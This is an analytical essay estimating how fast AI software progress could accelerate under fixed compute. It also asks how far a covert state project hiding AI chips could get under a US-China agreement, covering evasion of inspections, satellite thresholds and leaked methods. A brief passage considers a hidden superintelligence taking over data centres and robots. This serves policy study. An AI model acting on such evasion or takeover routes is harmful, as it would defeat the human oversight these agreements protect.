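A ceiling on the speed of software progress doesn't limit how far software can eventually improve. Suppose again that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much effective compute as human-level AI, and that algorithmic efficiency now triples every year. Better software alone would close the gap in about seven weeks at 32 times the present pace, and in about nine months at 5.7 times. But improvements get harder to find as software gets better. With the figure Forethought uses for this in its simulations, the jump would take about three months at 32 times the present pace, 17 months at 5.7 times, and nearly three years at 2.8 times.

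All of these are minimum times, because they assume an unlimited AI workforce from the first day. They are sensitive to small differences in *p*. With Davidson's weight and *p* at −0.2, the jump could be over before anyone could build a large data centre. At −0.4, it would last about as long as Colossus 2 took to reach a million H100e.

### Why Davidson expects a higher ceiling

Davidson thinks the most likely range for *p* in AI research is between −0.2 and 0, partly because he considers the economic estimates a poor guide. They are hard to make, and they come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers of the same quality, whereas AI researchers would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites,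 the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

Economists also tend to find a higher elasticity over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets more workers has too few machines for them, but over the years its owners find ways of working that suit a larger staff. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the long-run figure might apply almost at once. This is plausible for planning and coding, but reorganising cannot make a training run finish sooner unless it reduces the compute the run needs.

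His most important technical point is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. If a developer doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, it can run twice as many tests on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together on a fixed number of chips, so the ceiling in the formula no longer applies in its simple form.

A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though developers could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, as the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly require such large experiments. It is weaker evidence that progress does not partly depend on them, since the companies were also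 hiring researchers and buying chips for smaller experiments throughout that time.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. He thinks trillions of superintelligent researchers would surely speed up progress more than tenfold, because they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the process. He bases this on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could still insist on a low ceiling. A bottleneck on one route to better AI also need not stop progress on the others, and a developer needs only one route that uses little compute, such as giving models better tools.

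He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The jump to superintelligence assumed above is only a hundredfold rise, so his estimate is compatible with a considerably higher chance of that jump happening fast.

### What companies' spending shows

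Manufacturing is a poor stand-in for AI research, so researchers have looked for evidence from AI companies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimate how easily companies can replace labour with compute from how they respond to prices. The price of compute fell steeply over the period compared with researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and compute, and measured how strongly the mix responded.

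One of two estimates treats compute as the input to research and finds an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. This means that the two are strong substitutes and that a fixed stock of chips sets no ceiling on research output.

The second treats the number of frontier-sized experiments as the input, assuming that a developer must test ideas at close to the scale of its biggest models. Compute got cheaper, but the biggest models grew so much that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on experiments, which suggests that the experiments were necessary. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments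 also grows.

The second result is weakly supported because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so the data contain no real variation in one of the two inputs whose relationship the study estimates. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The ratio may also be far off, since Denain and Wu's later figures put final training runs at only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which leaves about nine times as much for everything else. This error would do no harm if it stayed the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

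The first result has a different weakness. If the size of the largest models didn't matter for research, adding it to the calculation should have left the elasticity unchanged, but the elasticity changed greatly. Whitfill and Wu therefore draw no firm conclusion. A 2026 paper they co-wrote with others on the economics of self-improving AI also calls their findings inconclusive.

### Whether small experiments predict large runs

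The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether a method that works in a small experiment will also work in a large training run. If it will, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can run thousands of small tests, enough to keep its AI researchers busy. If it won't, each serious test takes up a large part of the cluster.

Researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones. For example, developers extrapolate from small runs to choose a model's size and how much text to train it on. Predicting how well a new design will work in a large model is harder, and Chan and colleagues say that the available evidence does not settle whether small runs can do it. As described earlier, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that better methods help small models much less than large ones, which suggests that small tests would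 often miss a good idea.

A more basic problem is that better algorithms may not help without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an extreme example in which a system's ability equals its training compute multiplied by either its training compute or the quality of its algorithms, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising the quality of the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles ability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further does nothing until the developer gets more compute. In this example, an AI workforce could discover better methods that its cluster was too small to use.

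Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs only because their companies kept building larger clusters. A workforce with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that suited that stock. Nobody has tried this at scale, because no leading developer has stopped adding chips for long enough.

Companies could directly measure how labour and compute affect research progress by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this experiment but acknowledge its cost. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

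### A simulation with compute held constant

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all research at one company. They hold compute constant and replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

The simulation starts with a sudden speed-up of software progress. Davidson and Houlden got estimates of 10 to 28 times the recent pace from surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, but chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more compute, so eightfold software progress with no new chips is about four times the recent overall pace.

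What happens next depends on *r*. They estimate it by starting from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled, and then making several adjustments.

| Adjustment | Value of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, unadjusted | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after pre-training | 4 |
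| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters to design for | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up some easy gains by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are guesses, and the final value is close to the dividing line. The fourth row matters most for the hardware argument, because it cuts *r* by only a quarter to allow for the lack of new chips. Ho and Whitfill's calculation cuts the returns about threefold, which would make the fourth row 1.3 and the fifth about 0.75, so progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden reflect some of this uncertainty by letting *r* vary from 0.4 to 3.6.

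They also assume a limit to software progress, which they place 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can do all AI research. They base this partly on a comparison of the compute needed to train such a system with a human lifetime of learning. As software approaches the limit, *r* falls steadily to zero. With the median values, *r* drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, after roughly two years' worth of progress at the recent rate. Acceleration would therefore be brief, although the pace would stay well above today's for some time.

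| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI could easily progress more than 3 times as fast over a year as it has recently, and might progress more than 10 times as fast, but would not progress 30 times as fast without a radically new approach. Thirty years of progress in one year would take about 30 factors of ten in efficiency, far beyond their limit for such gains.

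The simulation counts a year of recent progress as a tenfold rise in effective compute, so a hundredfold gap equals about two years of progress. By its estimates, a developer would more likely than not close that gap within a year without buying any chips. This seriously challenges premise 1, but the simulation assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, which rules out a compute ceiling. In his note on bottlenecks, Davidson says this assumption is probably a little too generous. It matters little at the start, because the formula with *p* at −0.2 gives about a tenfold speed-up for 900 times the labour, which is more than the median of 8. It matters more once the AI workforce has grown thousands of times larger.

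Training time could also slow progress, because an AI workforce that found a better method every week would still have to wait months for each new model. A developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of improving the models, or it could keep improving one model after pre-training. Davidson and Houlden built a version of the simulation in which faster progress forces the developer to shorten its runs, and the main conclusions did not change.

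### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The simulation starts with AI that can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists and AI researchers, instead consider whether today's partial automation could sustain an acceleration. Their September 2026 paper describes a loop in which more research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research effort. If the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1, progress speeds up without any more people or chips.

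They have estimates for two links. They set the strength of the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, and the second at 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third link therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

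To see how close companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

Both figures are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean about 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of making a model are counted. If research effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. They also expect the gain per point to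 rise as models improve, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The companies' reports are clearer evidence of greater AI use than of faster progress. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that in March 2026 AI did 1% of its research and development work with people supervising only at a high level. By August the share was 26%. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The compute objection would predict this, since research needs more than code, but the same would happen if people still had to check and direct most of the work.

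Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that progress depends on which research tasks AI can do as well as on how many copies of it can run. No number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, a million copies of a weak AI model cannot do a research task that is beyond it. Progress therefore requires both that AI becomes able to do more kinds of research task and that each chip supplies more AI labour on the tasks AI can already do.

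Tadepalli's formula puts a ceiling on research when AI can do only part of it, even if AI labour is unlimited. The ceiling is about six times what human researchers could achieve alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. A developer needs enough AI labour to approach either ceiling.

An explosion requires returns above 1 on both kinds of progress. Tadepalli estimated the returns on capability at 3.45, using METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and the returns on efficiency at 1.07. Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of all draws.

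The result therefore depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, which is also the input on which published estimates differ most, by about a factor of ten. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Recent price data point towards the fast end. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, although cheaper chips and lower profit margins may explain some of the fall.

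Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, and leaves out the compute for experiments and for training new models. The 49% therefore applies only if neither runs short, and the probability should be lower if experiments are a real bottleneck. This also means the most detailed estimate of the chance of an explosion does not test the main hardware objection.

### Slower loops through chips

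A developer whose software progress hit a ceiling could raise the ceiling by adding chips. In the formula, the ceiling is proportional to *K*, so doubling the number of chips doubles the maximum pace. The developer would therefore have good reason to use its AI workforce to get more chips.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways AI could help supply hardware. AI could design better chips, or help build and run the factories that make them. Both would feed back into AI progress, as better software does, but much more slowly, because they would have to wait for chip production or new factories.

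Cunningham and colleagues add a feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which the developer spends on compute. This loop already operates, but it also depends on building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

All of these loops depend on people making, delivering and installing hardware, so premise 2 fully applies to them. If a software explosion faded early, the developer would have AI somewhat beyond human level but would need many more chips, and its orders for them would be hard to hide.

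## A hidden state project and how far behind it would fall

A state has a better chance than a company of hiding such orders, and it can also hold back chips already inside its borders. The most detailed public estimate of how much a state could gain this way comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. It follows Plan A, the agreement between the United States and China mentioned earlier, year by year until superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group thinks superintelligence would have come in 2030 without the agreement.

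Under Plan A the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can monitor the other. Either side could destroy the other's data centres if it was willing to lose its own. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan has to work even if both governments cheat as hard as they can. A covert project using hidden chips would eventually build the kind of AI that everyone else had agreed not to build, so the agreement can only hold for a limited time.

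### How many chips a state could hold back

Accounts of the group's estimate differ. Its supplement on covert projects gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could divert. This assumes that China starts a year before the deal and cheats competently, and that the United States enforces the deal competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for detection. One branch of the scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000 H100e. Alexander writes that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% untraced.

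Some of these figures are shares and others are quantities, so comparing them requires a world total. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave the scenario's total as about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The agreement takes full effect about a year later, when the total would be larger, so the last column of the table assumes that it has doubled.

| Figure | If the world has 200 million H100e | If it has 400 million |
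|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e (covert branch) | 0.25% | 0.13% |
| 1.5 million H100e (median) | 0.75% | 0.38% |
| 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 400,000 to 5.6 million |
| 1.5% (Alexander) | 3 million | 6 million |

If the total does double, the median is almost exactly in the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale, which may explain how the two are consistent. The 500,000 H100e in the covert branch is inside the interval either way, but it is only a third of the median, so the project in the story is fairly small. Alexander's 1.5% looks like the top of the interval, rounded up.

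Alexander applies his percentage to all existing chips in one passage and to China's chips in another, and the difference is large. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling implies that China has roughly 9% of the world's AI compute. If that share held, 1.5% of China's chips would be 0.14% of the world's, and hiding 1.5 million H100e out of 200 million worldwide would mean hiding about 8% of China's total.

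Epoch's median estimate for the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, which suggests that 500,000 could be obtained. The government would still have to collect them from their owners, and the chips would be at least four years old when the agreement began. The group does not claim much precision. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists covert projects among the subjects that need more research and says that team members had different intuitions about them.

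### Why one year of work could take fourteen

A reader calculated that, in the covert branch, the hidden project reaches the level of top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The pause begins in early 2030, and in the branch where companies keep racing, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader asked why the hidden project needs more than ten years to do one year of work. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project has very little of it. The hidden project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while roughly half of the world's 200 million go to AI research.

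The group used a model of AI progress together with a model of secret sites. A much simpler calculation, not the group's own, illustrates the reasoning. The hidden project has 0.5% of the 100 million H100e that the rest of the world uses for AI research. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumed in the model of a pause described earlier, the project moves at about 7% of the pace of the rest of the world, or 14 times slower. If progress depends less on compute, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the project is about 5 times slower.

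| Hidden compute, H100e | Share of 100 million | Times slower, exponent 0.5 | Times slower, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.2% | 22 | 6.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 14 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 million | 1.5% | 8 | 3.5 |
| 2.8 million | 2.8% | 6 | 2.9 |

If racing companies were one year from superintelligence in 2030, the last two columns also give the number of years the hidden project would need. A project that needed fourteen years would finish in 2044, the date the reader inferred. But a project of median size would need only about eight years by the square-root rule, and three and a half with the lower exponent. The ratio of chips can therefore explain a delay of more than a decade only if the project is small and progress depends heavily on compute. Alexander gives "somewhere north of a decade" for a project with 1.5% of the world's compute, so something else must be adding to the delay.

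Once AI systems do the research, a project short of chips is also short of researchers. A project with 0.5% of the chips could run only 0.5% as many AI researchers and experiments, and in the worst case its pace would fall to a two-hundredth. A large human staff could make up for some of this, but a secret project would have trouble hiring one.

At the speeds assumed earlier for Colossus, 500,000 H100e could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 20 days, so the hidden project would be a serious developer by 2026 standards. A run a hundred times larger would take more than five years on the same hardware, or nearly two years on 1.5 million H100e.

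### What inspectors could miss

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing such an agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if a dangerous model comes to need much less compute. Inspectors who doubt what a monitored site is doing can have its power cut, and they can track each new chip from the factory however few chips a violation takes.

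Finding hidden chips gets harder as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, and Koopmanschap and Barten think this task will fail first. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer records, and there are far more buildings of their size to check. A single site holding all 500,000 H100e in the covert branch would be about fifty times the satellite threshold. Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 398* that spreading training over many small sites weakens any control based on site size.

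Better methods are already bringing large training runs close to the satellite limit. By the earlier calculation, if the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 after two years with 10,800 H100s. With today's methods, a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would need 9.7 million H100s to finish in 100 days. The compute needed would have to fall almost a thousandfold for 10,000 to be enough, which would take a little over six years at threefold a year and a little under four at sixfold. Satellite searches could therefore stop being useful before a decade-long agreement ended, unless the agreement also slowed the improvement of methods. Alexander thinks that once people can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, governments that distrust each other can no longer make a deal work, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

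If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock cannot grow after the agreement starts, so they need to find the hidden chips only once, at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to check where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, which they could start doing immediately if they had access, or a mechanism on the chip could confirm its location remotely. A registered chip that stopped reporting its location would attract attention, but neither method would help with a chip that nobody had declared.

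The group's interval covers the compute that China could divert without giving the Americans *unambiguous* evidence, but real evidence may be easy to dispute. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect missiles after launch. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might instead be a panel of experts, who often disagree, concluding that one probably exists. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* adds that the people in charge can explain away evidence when it appears. If so, a government could divert more than 1.4%, because its rival might suspect the project and still not act.

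### If better methods reach the hidden project

Plan A requires AI companies to publish their research methods, though not their models' weights, so a hidden project could read about every improvement. In a passage of the scenario that the critique quotes, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. The scenario calls the discovery "a huge gift" to any covert projects. The American president and Xi Jinping argue, threaten each other and eventually agree to ban it.

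The critique objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even the loose version was a significant improvement on the present situation. That may be true, but a slow decision helps the hidden project, which can use a published method while the governments are still arguing about it.

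The group's main reply to leaks is that methods spread to hidden projects but chips do not, so regulators in Plan A hold back progress in methods and let open AI improve mainly through more chips. The group also expects companies to invest less in discoveries that rivals can copy at once. A commenter on the scenario passed on the counterargument that openness might attract more researchers, because they like to publish. One of the authors had found this compelling when a podcast host put it to him, and conceded that the slowdown "does in fact need to come from the regulatory side".

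Another critic doubts that regulators could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two. In the critic's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset that makes its model a little smarter. By the time the American regulator raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the technique, and nobody thinks the issue is worth a diplomatic fight.

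In the covert branch, the hidden project starts with 1/200th as many chips as the open world uses for research. By a rough calculation, if better methods triple efficiency each year and all of them leak, the project makes up for its missing chips in just under five years. If regulators halve the pace of improvement, it takes just under ten. In either case, the project then has as much effective compute as the racing companies had in 2030, when they were about a year from superintelligence. The delay of more than a decade therefore holds only if regulators at least halve the pace, or if a good part of the progress doesn't carry over to the hidden project. Some of it might not, since many methods help large training runs more than small ones. But the calculation leaves out the hidden project's own discoveries, which could shorten the delay.

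Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that he thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. If he is right, slowing research done in the open would deprive a hidden project in China of its main source of ideas.

One reader suggested restricting publication instead, so that only researchers with security clearance learned of new methods. Another pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would still know them. If a very efficient method turned up, each could run superintelligent systems without the other finding out, so secrecy would not stop the two governments that signed the deal from breaking it, though it would protect it against everyone else.

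### If the hidden project finds a method closer to the brain

A very efficient method would make the number of hidden chips almost irrelevant. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, one H100 does about as much calculation per second as a human brain. A reader of the scenario noted that a project with 1.5 million H100e could therefore simulate a brain at 100 times normal speed and give it 25 years of experience in three months. It could then train copies in ten thousand specialities. At about 100 H100e each, the copies would need a million H100e, leaving half a million spare.

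A member of the group replied that the worry about efficient methods supports the plan, because Plan A limits progress in methods, not chips, and added that 1.5 million was the figure before detection. Neither point covers a hidden project that discovers efficient methods itself. Another reader asked what would stop such a project from recreating the methods that everyone else had banned. A ban on published research clearly could not stop it.

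The answer depends on whether finding such a method takes a lot of compute. A commenter who defends the plan estimates that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale, which would make a discovery by a small project unlikely. In one branch of another scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, AI systems help invent a brain-like method after taking over AI research, and superintelligence follows within a few months. In that case, the hidden project would probably make the discovery long after the leaders could have.

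If Byrnes is right that about ten H100s could train a human-level system, an agreement about chips would do little good. The estimate of more than a decade depends on the assumption that progress will keep needing a lot of compute.

### If the agreement breaks down

Plan A makes the hidden project relatively small partly by letting everyone else build more chips. Tom Davidson, who wrote several of the takeoff models described earlier, calls these extra chips "dry tinder", according to *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. While the agreement lasts, regulators keep those chips out of research that would lead to an intelligence explosion. If the agreement collapsed, the chips' owners could quickly switch them to that research, and the jump would start with far more hardware than it would have had in 2030.

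The agreement could plausibly collapse. Alexander lists arms-control agreements that ended early, including the nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. The group grants that a version of Plan A could limit chips while letting methods improve, and that it would be easier to enforce. But the hidden project would then have a larger share of the world's chips and better methods to copy.

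A critic of the scenario would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines that equip them. The critic estimates that rebuilding them and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new agreement. Kokotajlo thinks this could be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries that a covert project with 100,000 chips might gain a much larger advantage if the world had stopped making chips than if it were full of them. By 2040, the project could have made its methods 10 or 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

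The critic answers that a hidden superintelligence could do less harm in a world without much compute or many robots, since it would have to build its own, and other countries would notice the factories. Under Plan A, it could instead try to take over some of the existing large data centres and robots. This is a serious objection to Plan A, because it means a hidden project could become dangerous without ever matching the open world in chips.

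### What secrecy costs

Keeping a project hidden would take money, people and equipment. The project could not sell its models, so it would get no income or feedback from customers. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, 500,000 H100s would cost about $8.8 billion a year, and 1.5 million about $26 billion. Large states can afford that, but customer feedback would be harder to replace. Publicly released AI systems might not help the project's researchers much either, since the scenario calls for those systems to be bad at AI research.

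Any employee could also inform on the project. Several of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. A project that recruited well-known scientists would risk someone noticing that they had stopped publishing, while one that relied on unknown scientists would have less experience to draw on. Staff would also leave over the years and take what they knew with them.

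Hardware also wears out, and the critic who wants to dismantle the factories believes most AI chips break after about five years of use. A project that needed fourteen years would then need nearly three sets of chips, but under Plan A inspectors would track every new one from the factory. Running the chips less would make them last longer but slow the research. If half of them failed and the project could not replace them, the square-root rule implies that the remaining work would take about 1.4 times as long.

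The AI Futures Project thinks the United States would very likely discover a covert project of 500,000 H100e, though it is more confident in its claim about 2040. The scenario assumes that by then reliable lie detectors and ways of checking AI data centres without exposing private data would make the two governments very confident that no such project existed. The critic puts the chance that spies would uncover one at more than 70%, and expects the other side would then bomb it.

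The longer a project takes, the more likely it is that someone finds it. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, a five-year project has a 41% chance of being found before it finishes, and a fourteen-year project has a 77% chance. Leaked methods would shorten a hidden project's work and so give inspectors and spies less time to find it.
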